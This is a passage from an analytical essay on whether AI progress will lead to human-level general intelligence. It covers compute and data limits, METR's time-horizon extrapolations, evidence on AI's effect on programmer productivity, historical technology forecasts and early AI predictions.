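An important limitation of the experiment is that Patel and Han's models used a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a leading model. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text than large models, which can absorb poor text along with good. The main value of better designs may also be that many of them made very large training runs possible. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues use. Improvements that help only at large scale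 could explain some of the difference.

Developers can also make new data, known as synthetic data. Training a model repeatedly on its own raw output can make it worse, but developers can filter the output. In mathematics, for example, a model can attempt a problem many times, and developers can keep only the answers that a computer has verified. Genewein and colleagues think that such methods, along with simulations and reinforcement learning, will probably mean that a shortage of data slows progress rather than stops it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and have no particular reason to think it will fail, but they consider it a crucial unknown.

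*A deliberate stop.* Governments or companies could also halt progress after an accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues list this as a possible limit but caution that commercial and international rivalry might override it.

### Diminishing returns

Even if the inputs keep growing, each new unit might produce less progress. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

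Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but not the last tenth, the program would run at most ten times faster. Some physical limits are also close. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing them more densely makes it harder to keep chips from overheating.

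Moore's law supports both sides. Research became eighteen times less productive, but transistor counts kept doubling for decades because companies kept increasing their research effort. AI companies have been increasing theirs too. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could make it much easier to expand research, since training human researchers takes years but getting more copies of an artificial one running takes only hours or weeks. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. They accept that these researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and that progress may eventually become too expensive to sustain.

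Thorstad's other main argument is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in performance. He cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But the result depends partly on the units. Chess ratings are designed so that each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites people who disagree to suggest a measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate, although it covers far fewer kinds of work than he has in mind.

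El Louadi tries to show diminishing returns directly. By his figures, annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU benchmark shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The spending is real, but leading models were already scoring close to the maximum that MMLU's faulty questions allow, so gains had to shrink whatever was happening to the models' abilities.

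Thorstad's case is much stronger than this, but it is against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Going so far beyond it would take many rounds of improvement, over which even a slight decline in research productivity would add up to a severe one. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". How much they should delay a forecast of human-level AI therefore depends on how far today's systems still have to go.

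## Would the trend, if it held, lead to human-level general intelligence?

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it is easy to calculate when AI will manage software tasks that take a person a month or a year. It is much less clear whether such an AI would be AGI, because AGI would have to do most economically valuable work, and the horizon measures success on self-contained tasks with checkable results.

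### Extending the line

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours by METR's estimate. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times (log₂ 13.9) to reach it. At the doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, 130.8 days, this would take 497 days, until June 2027. At the long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, it would take until February 2028. The table gives the same calculation for a working year of 2,000 hours and for a hundred such years.

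| Horizon | Success rate | Doublings needed | Date at 130.8 days each | Date at 196.5 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 50% | 3.8 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year | 50% | 7.4 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Working month | 80% | 7.4 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Working year | 80% | 11.0 | January 2030 | December 2031 |
| 100 working years | 80% | 17.6 | May 2032 | July 2035 |

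The 80 percent rows start from Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon of about one hour and use the growth rate of the 50 percent horizon. METR has found that the two horizons have grown at roughly the same rate so far. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent delays the projected date for tasks that take a working month by as much as raising the task length from a month to a year.

Errors in the starting point matter less. If the correct figure for Opus 4.6 is about seven hours, as measured on METR's private tasks, the 50 percent dates come three to five months later.

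The two trends imply a horizon of between 35 and 60 hours for the best models by early December 2026, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

### Which horizon would be enough?

Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, asked in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether it would take a horizon of 100 years. An Automated Coder is a narrower milestone than AGI. The group defines it as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. On the table's assumptions, AI would reach the two horizons about four to five and a half years apart.

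In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now write that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does.

The doubt about finite horizons comes from the argument that an AI able to match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, the doubling time must eventually get shorter. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how quickly the doubling time would shorten. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only that speed can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to about 2050.

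Kwa thinks the model should not be so sensitive to it. He built a simpler one, with 8 parameters instead of 33, and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

Another possible threshold is the task length at which an AI stops matching people, who also fail more often on long tasks. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure at more than 800,000 years. But METR's human testers had no strong incentive to succeed. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure falls to 36 minutes. The estimated date of human-level performance, which covers only METR's tasks, moves much less, from early to late 2026.

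Lifland and colleagues prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

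This threshold is easier to interpret than a horizon, because an AI that does nearly all the programming should make engineers many times faster. The starting value is harder to measure. If the true uplift in August was only 1.2, the same calculation puts the threshold 33 months later, in May 2029.

### Work that the tasks leave out

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first announced the measure, compares it to an idea of the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A one-month AGI would need a month-long horizon in law, accounting and management as well as in software.

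METR's tasks require no knowledge of an organisation's past decisions, customers or unwritten rules. They also involve no conversation with a person, whereas most projects that last months require people to work together. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that could show which is true. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about the limits of METR's benchmark, most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. So the measure probably becomes less relevant to real jobs at the longer horizons that the extrapolation has to cover.

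How long a task an AI can handle depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can often complete very large software projects when checking is easy and cheap. But a program can pass every test and still be poor work. A March 2026 item in METR's *Notes* looks at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, and reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed its tests. This standard is somewhat unfair to the AI, because a human programmer would usually get the maintainer's comments and a chance to fix the problems.

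Kwa thinks benchmarks will keep overstating ability because anything a computer can grade can also serve as a reinforcement learning exercise, and companies train their models on huge numbers of these exercises. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* claims more broadly that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles complex professional work.

AI has shorter horizons on some tasks that require seeing or acting in the physical world. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. That puts screen-based work five to seven doublings behind software, or about two to three and a half years if it improves at the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. A forecaster who counts only mental work, as Todd does, can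 ignore physical tasks like making coffee, but not screen-based tasks, because they make up much of office work.

*Learning on the job.* Kokotajlo doubts most claims about what current methods can't do, because developers have overcome one supposed limit after another. He takes two more seriously, that current methods can't learn continuously from experience and that they can't learn from as few examples as people need. He says he would not be very surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level on both, but he also finds it plausible that AI will reach that level within a few years.

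He also suggests ways around the problem. A company could pool the experience of all the deployed copies of a model, let the model keep a huge store of notes, and retrain it regularly. METR's horizon can't show whether this would work, because an agent can succeed at METR's tasks without having learned anything from earlier jobs.

### Reliability

A company can't hand a task to a model just because the task falls within the model's 50 percent horizon. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, for instance when a mistake would be costly and hard to notice. A rough calculation with METR's formula puts Opus 4.6's 98 percent horizon at less than a minute, given its 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon of one hour.

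That figure is unreliable because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. If 2 percent of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model would seem to have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

Even the 80 percent horizon is in dispute. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the estimate rose by up to 100 percent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's original estimate is already about ten times too high. METR's curve doesn't allow for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so its figure applies to a typical task. An AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time on a typical one-hour task will do worse on a mix of one-hour tasks that includes unusually hard ones.

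*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured models' reliability on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question and calculated from the results how often a model would get a whole group right four times over, or 16 correct answers in a row.

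The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent on the stricter measure, which required 16 correct answers in a row. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would meet that requirement only 61 percent of the time. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Still, small gaps between models on single tries became much larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first and 29.4 points on the second.

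These results don't establish that people are more reliable than AI. The human testers answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could answer. Kelly and colleagues did not test how consistent people were across repeated tries and variations of the questions. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

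The kinds of mistakes the models made are better evidence of a gap. People did best on questions about pictures, while errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. Reasoning models may therefore have improved visual abilities much less than programming.

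### What happens when programmers use AI

AI's measured abilities are strongest in programming, so that is the best place to check whether they make work faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks that their own software projects needed, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

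The main tools were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average, but they were harder for an AI than their length suggests. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers had worked on them for five years and knew things that the AI would have had to work out, so the same tools might have helped a newcomer.

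The trial is now far out of date. METR began another in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), though both intervals include no change.

The true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much.

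Surveys give higher figures. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive display of their data. Seven people reported on two or more questions that their work had become at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine the work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

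Faster coding can also create more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 programmers. Individual gains persisted in 2026, but bugs per programmer, incidents per code change and time spent reviewing code all grew several times faster than those gains.

METR ran a role-playing game to find out how much a month-long horizon would help. Kwa (2026) had three colleagues plan two days of work as if they had AI with a 200-hour horizon. Most guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026. Kwa also sketched a future project that would take about 42 days, with only about eight hours needed for the AI's part. The rest would be spent on running experiments, collecting data from people, and reviews.

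A threefold gain in speed from a 17-fold longer horizon implies that speed rises roughly as the horizon to the power of 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon would then make people about 31 percent faster, and making them twice as fast would take more than two and a half doublings. Kwa warns against relying on the number, which comes from guesses made in a two-hour game. Still, METR's staff did not expect an AI past the one-month threshold to replace them.

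### From ability to economic effect

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It doesn't isolate the effect of AI, but it makes an enormous effect unlikely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should expect such a gap. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. Companies have to turn a model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories went through a similar process when they adopted electricity.

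In a 2025 presentation, Narayanan cited estimates that people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people got about 25 percent more done in the hours when they used it. Even if AI had doubled their output in those hours, productivity would have risen by at most 3.5 percent. Use has probably grown since, but a tool can be very useful and still hardly affect national statistics if people use it for a small share of their working hours.

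The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that AI's abilities have grown rapidly and will keep doing so, but he expects this to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

AGI is defined by what AI can do, so a forecast of it could be right even if employers took decades to make full use of it. But Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back AI's abilities. He thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real settings. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

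People who expect AGI soon can reply that AI research is an exception. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries to adapt. This is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, in a year when national productivity growth was unremarkable. Kokotajlo adds that AI may not need humanlike continual learning to automate most AI research, and that the faster research could then produce any abilities AI still lacked.

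Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Both sides could therefore be right about the next few years, with very fast progress inside AI companies and slow change elsewhere.

They disagree more deeply about whether faster AI research could produce general ability by itself. To do that research, an AI needs to judge well which experiments are worth running. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, but only on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's latest tests, models were still poor at more open-ended research. Even an AI that could do all the research at an AI company might need years of experience in hospitals and courts and on building sites to learn the work people do there, unless it also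 found a way to learn from much less data.

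## Do forecasters usually underestimate new technologies?

The fourth premise of the exponential argument is that people who judge the future by the small gains of the past will be surprised. Its supporters often cite eminent people who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, most famously aircraft, nuclear energy and solar power. Some of these dismissals were narrower or less confident than usually reported, and equally eminent people have promised technologies that came decades late or not at all.

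### Flight and nuclear energy

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was one of the most famous American scientists of his time. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that a flying machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". Doubling a machine's length, width and height multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so larger machines are at a disadvantage. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be built by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

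The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed. A machine twice as large in every dimension has twice as much weight on each square metre of wing, which it can support by flying about 1.4 times as fast.

Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage from October 1903 in which Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever land. He wrote that only speed keeps the machine up, so once the pilot stops "he falls a dead mass". Glider pilots had already landed safely thousands of times. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights eight weeks later.

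Newcomb's most quoted sentence is narrower than its reputation. He wrote that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances, which left room for short hops and new discoveries. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* gives the sentence as proof that he thought flying machines absurd. His claim was still wrong, because the Wrights used ordinary materials and a petrol engine, and by the end of 1908 Wilbur Wright had stayed in the air for more than two hours.

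A favourite example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The source is his 1908 speech in France, in which he told the story against himself. He had made the remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, and within months the brothers were testing new wing shapes in a wind tunnel. He was probably expressing discouragement more than making a considered forecast.

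The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nuclear fission was not discovered until the end of 1938, although people often describe his remark as a dismissal of it. Rutherford was discussing the method of his day, firing particles at atoms, and he was right that it used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to generalise from that method to all others. Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more.

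Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. Leo Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Fermi had called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten percent. The claim that Fermi was 90 percent sure it could not happen comes from this remark. But events with a ten percent chance happen about one time in ten, so this single case is weak evidence that he judged badly.

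### Solar power

Official projections of solar power are better evidence of underestimation, because they are numerical and forecasters repeated the error for years. In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that figure in 2016. The projection implied a doubling about every six years, but capacity actually doubled about every two. The agency's later outlooks kept projecting roughly level yearly installations while actual installations kept rising.

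The agency says in its defence that these were scenarios showing what would happen if governments added no new policies. Governments did add subsidies, which explains some of the gap. But panels also became cheaper much faster than the agency assumed, partly because manufacturers learned from making so many of them.

### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used the cases of Wright, Fermi and Rutherford to argue that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

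Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He then argues that no event will do the same for AGI. Two or three years before a technology works, even the people building it may think it is decades away. Outsiders are worse placed to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders know less. Experts also tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with today's tools, when better tools may soon make it easy. An expert who says "fifty years" may therefore mean only that they can't see how to do it, which feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He concludes that the signs will always be open to dispute, so anyone who waits for an undeniable one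 before preparing will wait too long.

Yudkowsky does not infer that AGI is near. He accepts that people also said "decades" when a technology really was decades away. His claim is that the statement carries little information, and probability theory shows what this depends on. After an expert says "decades", the odds that the technology is near become

new odds = old odds × P("decades" if near) / P("decades" if far)

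If experts say "decades" 90 percent of the time whether a technology is near or far away, their forecast doesn't change the odds that it is near. If they say it 90 percent of the time when the technology is far away but only 30 percent of the time when it is near, the odds fall to a third of what they were. The cases of Wright and Fermi show that experts sometimes say "decades" when a technology is near. A handful of famous mistakes isn't enough to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, which requires counting how often experts say "decades" in each situation.

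The point about tools is sound even without a count. It is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a technology is far away, but it does not make any particular early date more likely.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Fusion joins light atoms, as the sun does. By 1975, no fusion experiment had produced more energy than it took in. In December 2022, an experiment for the first time released more energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but this was still far less than the electricity needed to run the lasers.

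Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion. If he meant fission, he was right that reactors would supply a lot of electricity, but they cost so much to build that the electricity was never nearly free.

The forecasts of supersonic travel extended a real trend. The cruising speed of airliners had risen about sixfold between the mid-1920s and the late 1950s, and another doubling would have taken it past the speed of sound. Engineers achieved this on time, and Concorde first flew in 1969. Airlines had taken options on more than seventy, but only fourteen entered service. Concorde burned too much fuel, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, and airliners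 kept flying at about the speed they had reached in the late 1950s.

### Why lists of errors prove little

Anyone can make a long list of technologies that forecasters underestimated, or of ones they overestimated, but neither list shows which mistake is more common. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions and were right about 950 of them. The 50 mistakes would still be enough to fill a book. If the experts had instead been wrong about 950, a book with room for 50 examples could look much the same.

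People rarely record correct dismissals, because an invention that never worked leaves little to write about. Newcomb's article contains one such dismissal. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and scientists who called this absurd faced ridicule. Newcomb agreed with the scientists, and compared the scheme to blowing up the water in New York Harbor to make a high tide. He was right, but only his opinion of aircraft appears in the lists.

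He also anticipated how people would use his mistake. He objected to the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and said it was especially weak for wonders that people had long sought and never found. His objection is still a good one, even though he was wrong about flight.

### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

A fairer method is to score every forecast in a set, whether or not it became famous. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) does this for 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores forecasts from five publications, one of them a novel. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* reports how volunteers scored predictions from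 Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong later organised a second round for a different set of Kurzweil's predictions.

| Forecasts | Made in | For | Number | Judges | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 1967 | 2000 | 100 | 8 experts | about 45% |
| Military technology | 1990s | 2020 | 81 | 10 Army scientists | 76% (average score) |
| Kurzweil, first set | 1999 | 2009 | 172 | 9 volunteers | 42% |
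| Kurzweil, second set | 1999 | 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | about 24% |

The figures are not directly comparable, because each study defined success differently. Albright's judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a baffling one), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

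Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these forecasts. If they meant that this many would come true, they were far too confident. Muehlhauser thinks they did, because they also listed "less likely" innovations with chances that could be as high as 83 percent, so the chances on the first list must have been higher.

Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing had been getting steadily more powerful and cheaper, so forecasters could extend the trend and ask what it would make possible. This is good evidence for extrapolating in computing, though these forecasts were about specific applications, which are much easier to define than general intelligence.

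Kott and Perconti found a similar difference. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology scored 87 percent on average, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 65 percent.

Generous scoring rules partly explain their high overall score. A technology counted as available if any country had built and tested a working system, even if no army had adopted it. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit, and the scorers ignored caveats in the original forecasts. A technology that arrived long before 2020 also counted as a success. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who required an event to happen close to the predicted year. For a forecast twenty years ahead, that meant between fourteen and twenty-six years after the forecast. Only 14 percent of forecasts that looked more than about a decade ahead passed this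 test.

Kurzweil's scores also depend on who is judging. A second group of volunteers gave his predictions for 2009 a score of only 30 percent, while Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 by one count and 127 out of 147 by another. Many of the predictions rest on the same assumption about computer hardware, so they are not independent. Still, when he was wrong, he was usually too early. Five of his predictions for 2019 were false according to every judge who rated them. Most of the five were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch.

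These studies were bound to find a good deal of overestimation, because a list of technologies that someone expects to arrive can only be wrong about the ones that don't. It omits any technologies that the forecasters didn't foresee. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They cite one small exception, in which researchers in 1981 predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct.

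The scored record therefore contradicts the idea that futurists are usually too cautious, but it can't tell us how often sceptics are.

### What experiments show about exponential growth

The best evidence that people underestimate growth comes from psychology laboratories. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponential growth as a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct value.

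Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the pattern with a simple model. If each number in a series is e^b times the one before, people continue it as if the multiplier were

α·e^(βb)

Here α is usually close to 1, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs.

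Suppose an index rises from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It is multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so it should reach about 22,000 five years later. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would use a multiplier of only 1.22 and predict about 400. That is less than the 613 they would get by adding the latest annual increase five times.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed, but other experiments have found the same bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 46 percent. The estimates were too high on the first three days and too low on the last two.

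*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people were no better at extrapolating exponential growth when they were given longer series. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that people's willingness to pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would help them, which suggests that they don't understand where their errors come from.

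Changing how the growth is presented works better. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed people falling series instead, such as the amount of petrol a dollar buys rather than the price of petrol, the typical β rose to about 0.6 and the best quarter of the group answered about correctly. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports less bias when people learned the doubling time instead of the percentage growth rate. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated growth most on ordinary graphs and much less on graphs with a logarithmic axis.

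These experiments support part of the fourth premise. Someone who sees AI's progress on an ordinary graph will probably underestimate where the curve leads if it continues. But the researchers decided in advance that the trends in their experiments would continue. Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen "if nothing will stop" the trend, so a person who expected it to level off would have got the answer wrong. Outside the laboratory, trends often do level off, so a habit of guessing low may have served people well.

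The bias also can't explain most of the famous dismissals. Newcomb and Rutherford erred because they found that none of the methods they knew of would work and failed to imagine a better one, not because they misread a growth curve.

### Invention and spread

A forecast can be wrong about when a technology becomes possible or about how quickly people take it up. Newcomb, Rutherford and Bhabha were wrong about what would become possible. The solar projections were wrong about how quickly people would take up solar power, since engineers had already made practical solar cells in 1954. Concorde's supporters correctly expected the aircraft to work but misjudged its market.

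Useful inventions can spread very slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share did not reach half until about 1920.

The delay came mostly from how factories were built. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through overhead shafts and belts, so engineers stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the shafts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. This often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still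 made money.

Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most business meetings would take place remotely in 2019. Both predictions were false that year, but by the spring of 2020 both had arguably come true in many countries. The technology had hardly changed, but the pandemic had given people a reason to use it.

Solar power spread faster than electric motors partly because it required less rebuilding. Factories can make identical panels by the million, installers can add them a few at a time, and at first the existing grid could carry the power. As solar's share of the supply grows, it needs more batteries and transmission lines, which take longer to build.

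## How have forecasts about AI turned out?

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. Over the past decade, AI capabilities have more often arrived sooner than forecast, above all in mathematics.

### Early promises and funding collapses

The organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that a small group of scientists could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong and two colleagues, uses the workshop and four other case studies to show that experts are generally overconfident.

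Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, made more exact forecasts in a speech published in 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had clearly happened by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late. A year earlier, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Most theories in psychology still aren't programs.

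Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. In 1985, the most successful commercial AI systems followed hand-written rules to do narrow jobs, such as choosing the parts for a computer order.

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. But he had written in a 1967 book that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, a forecast that was also far too early.

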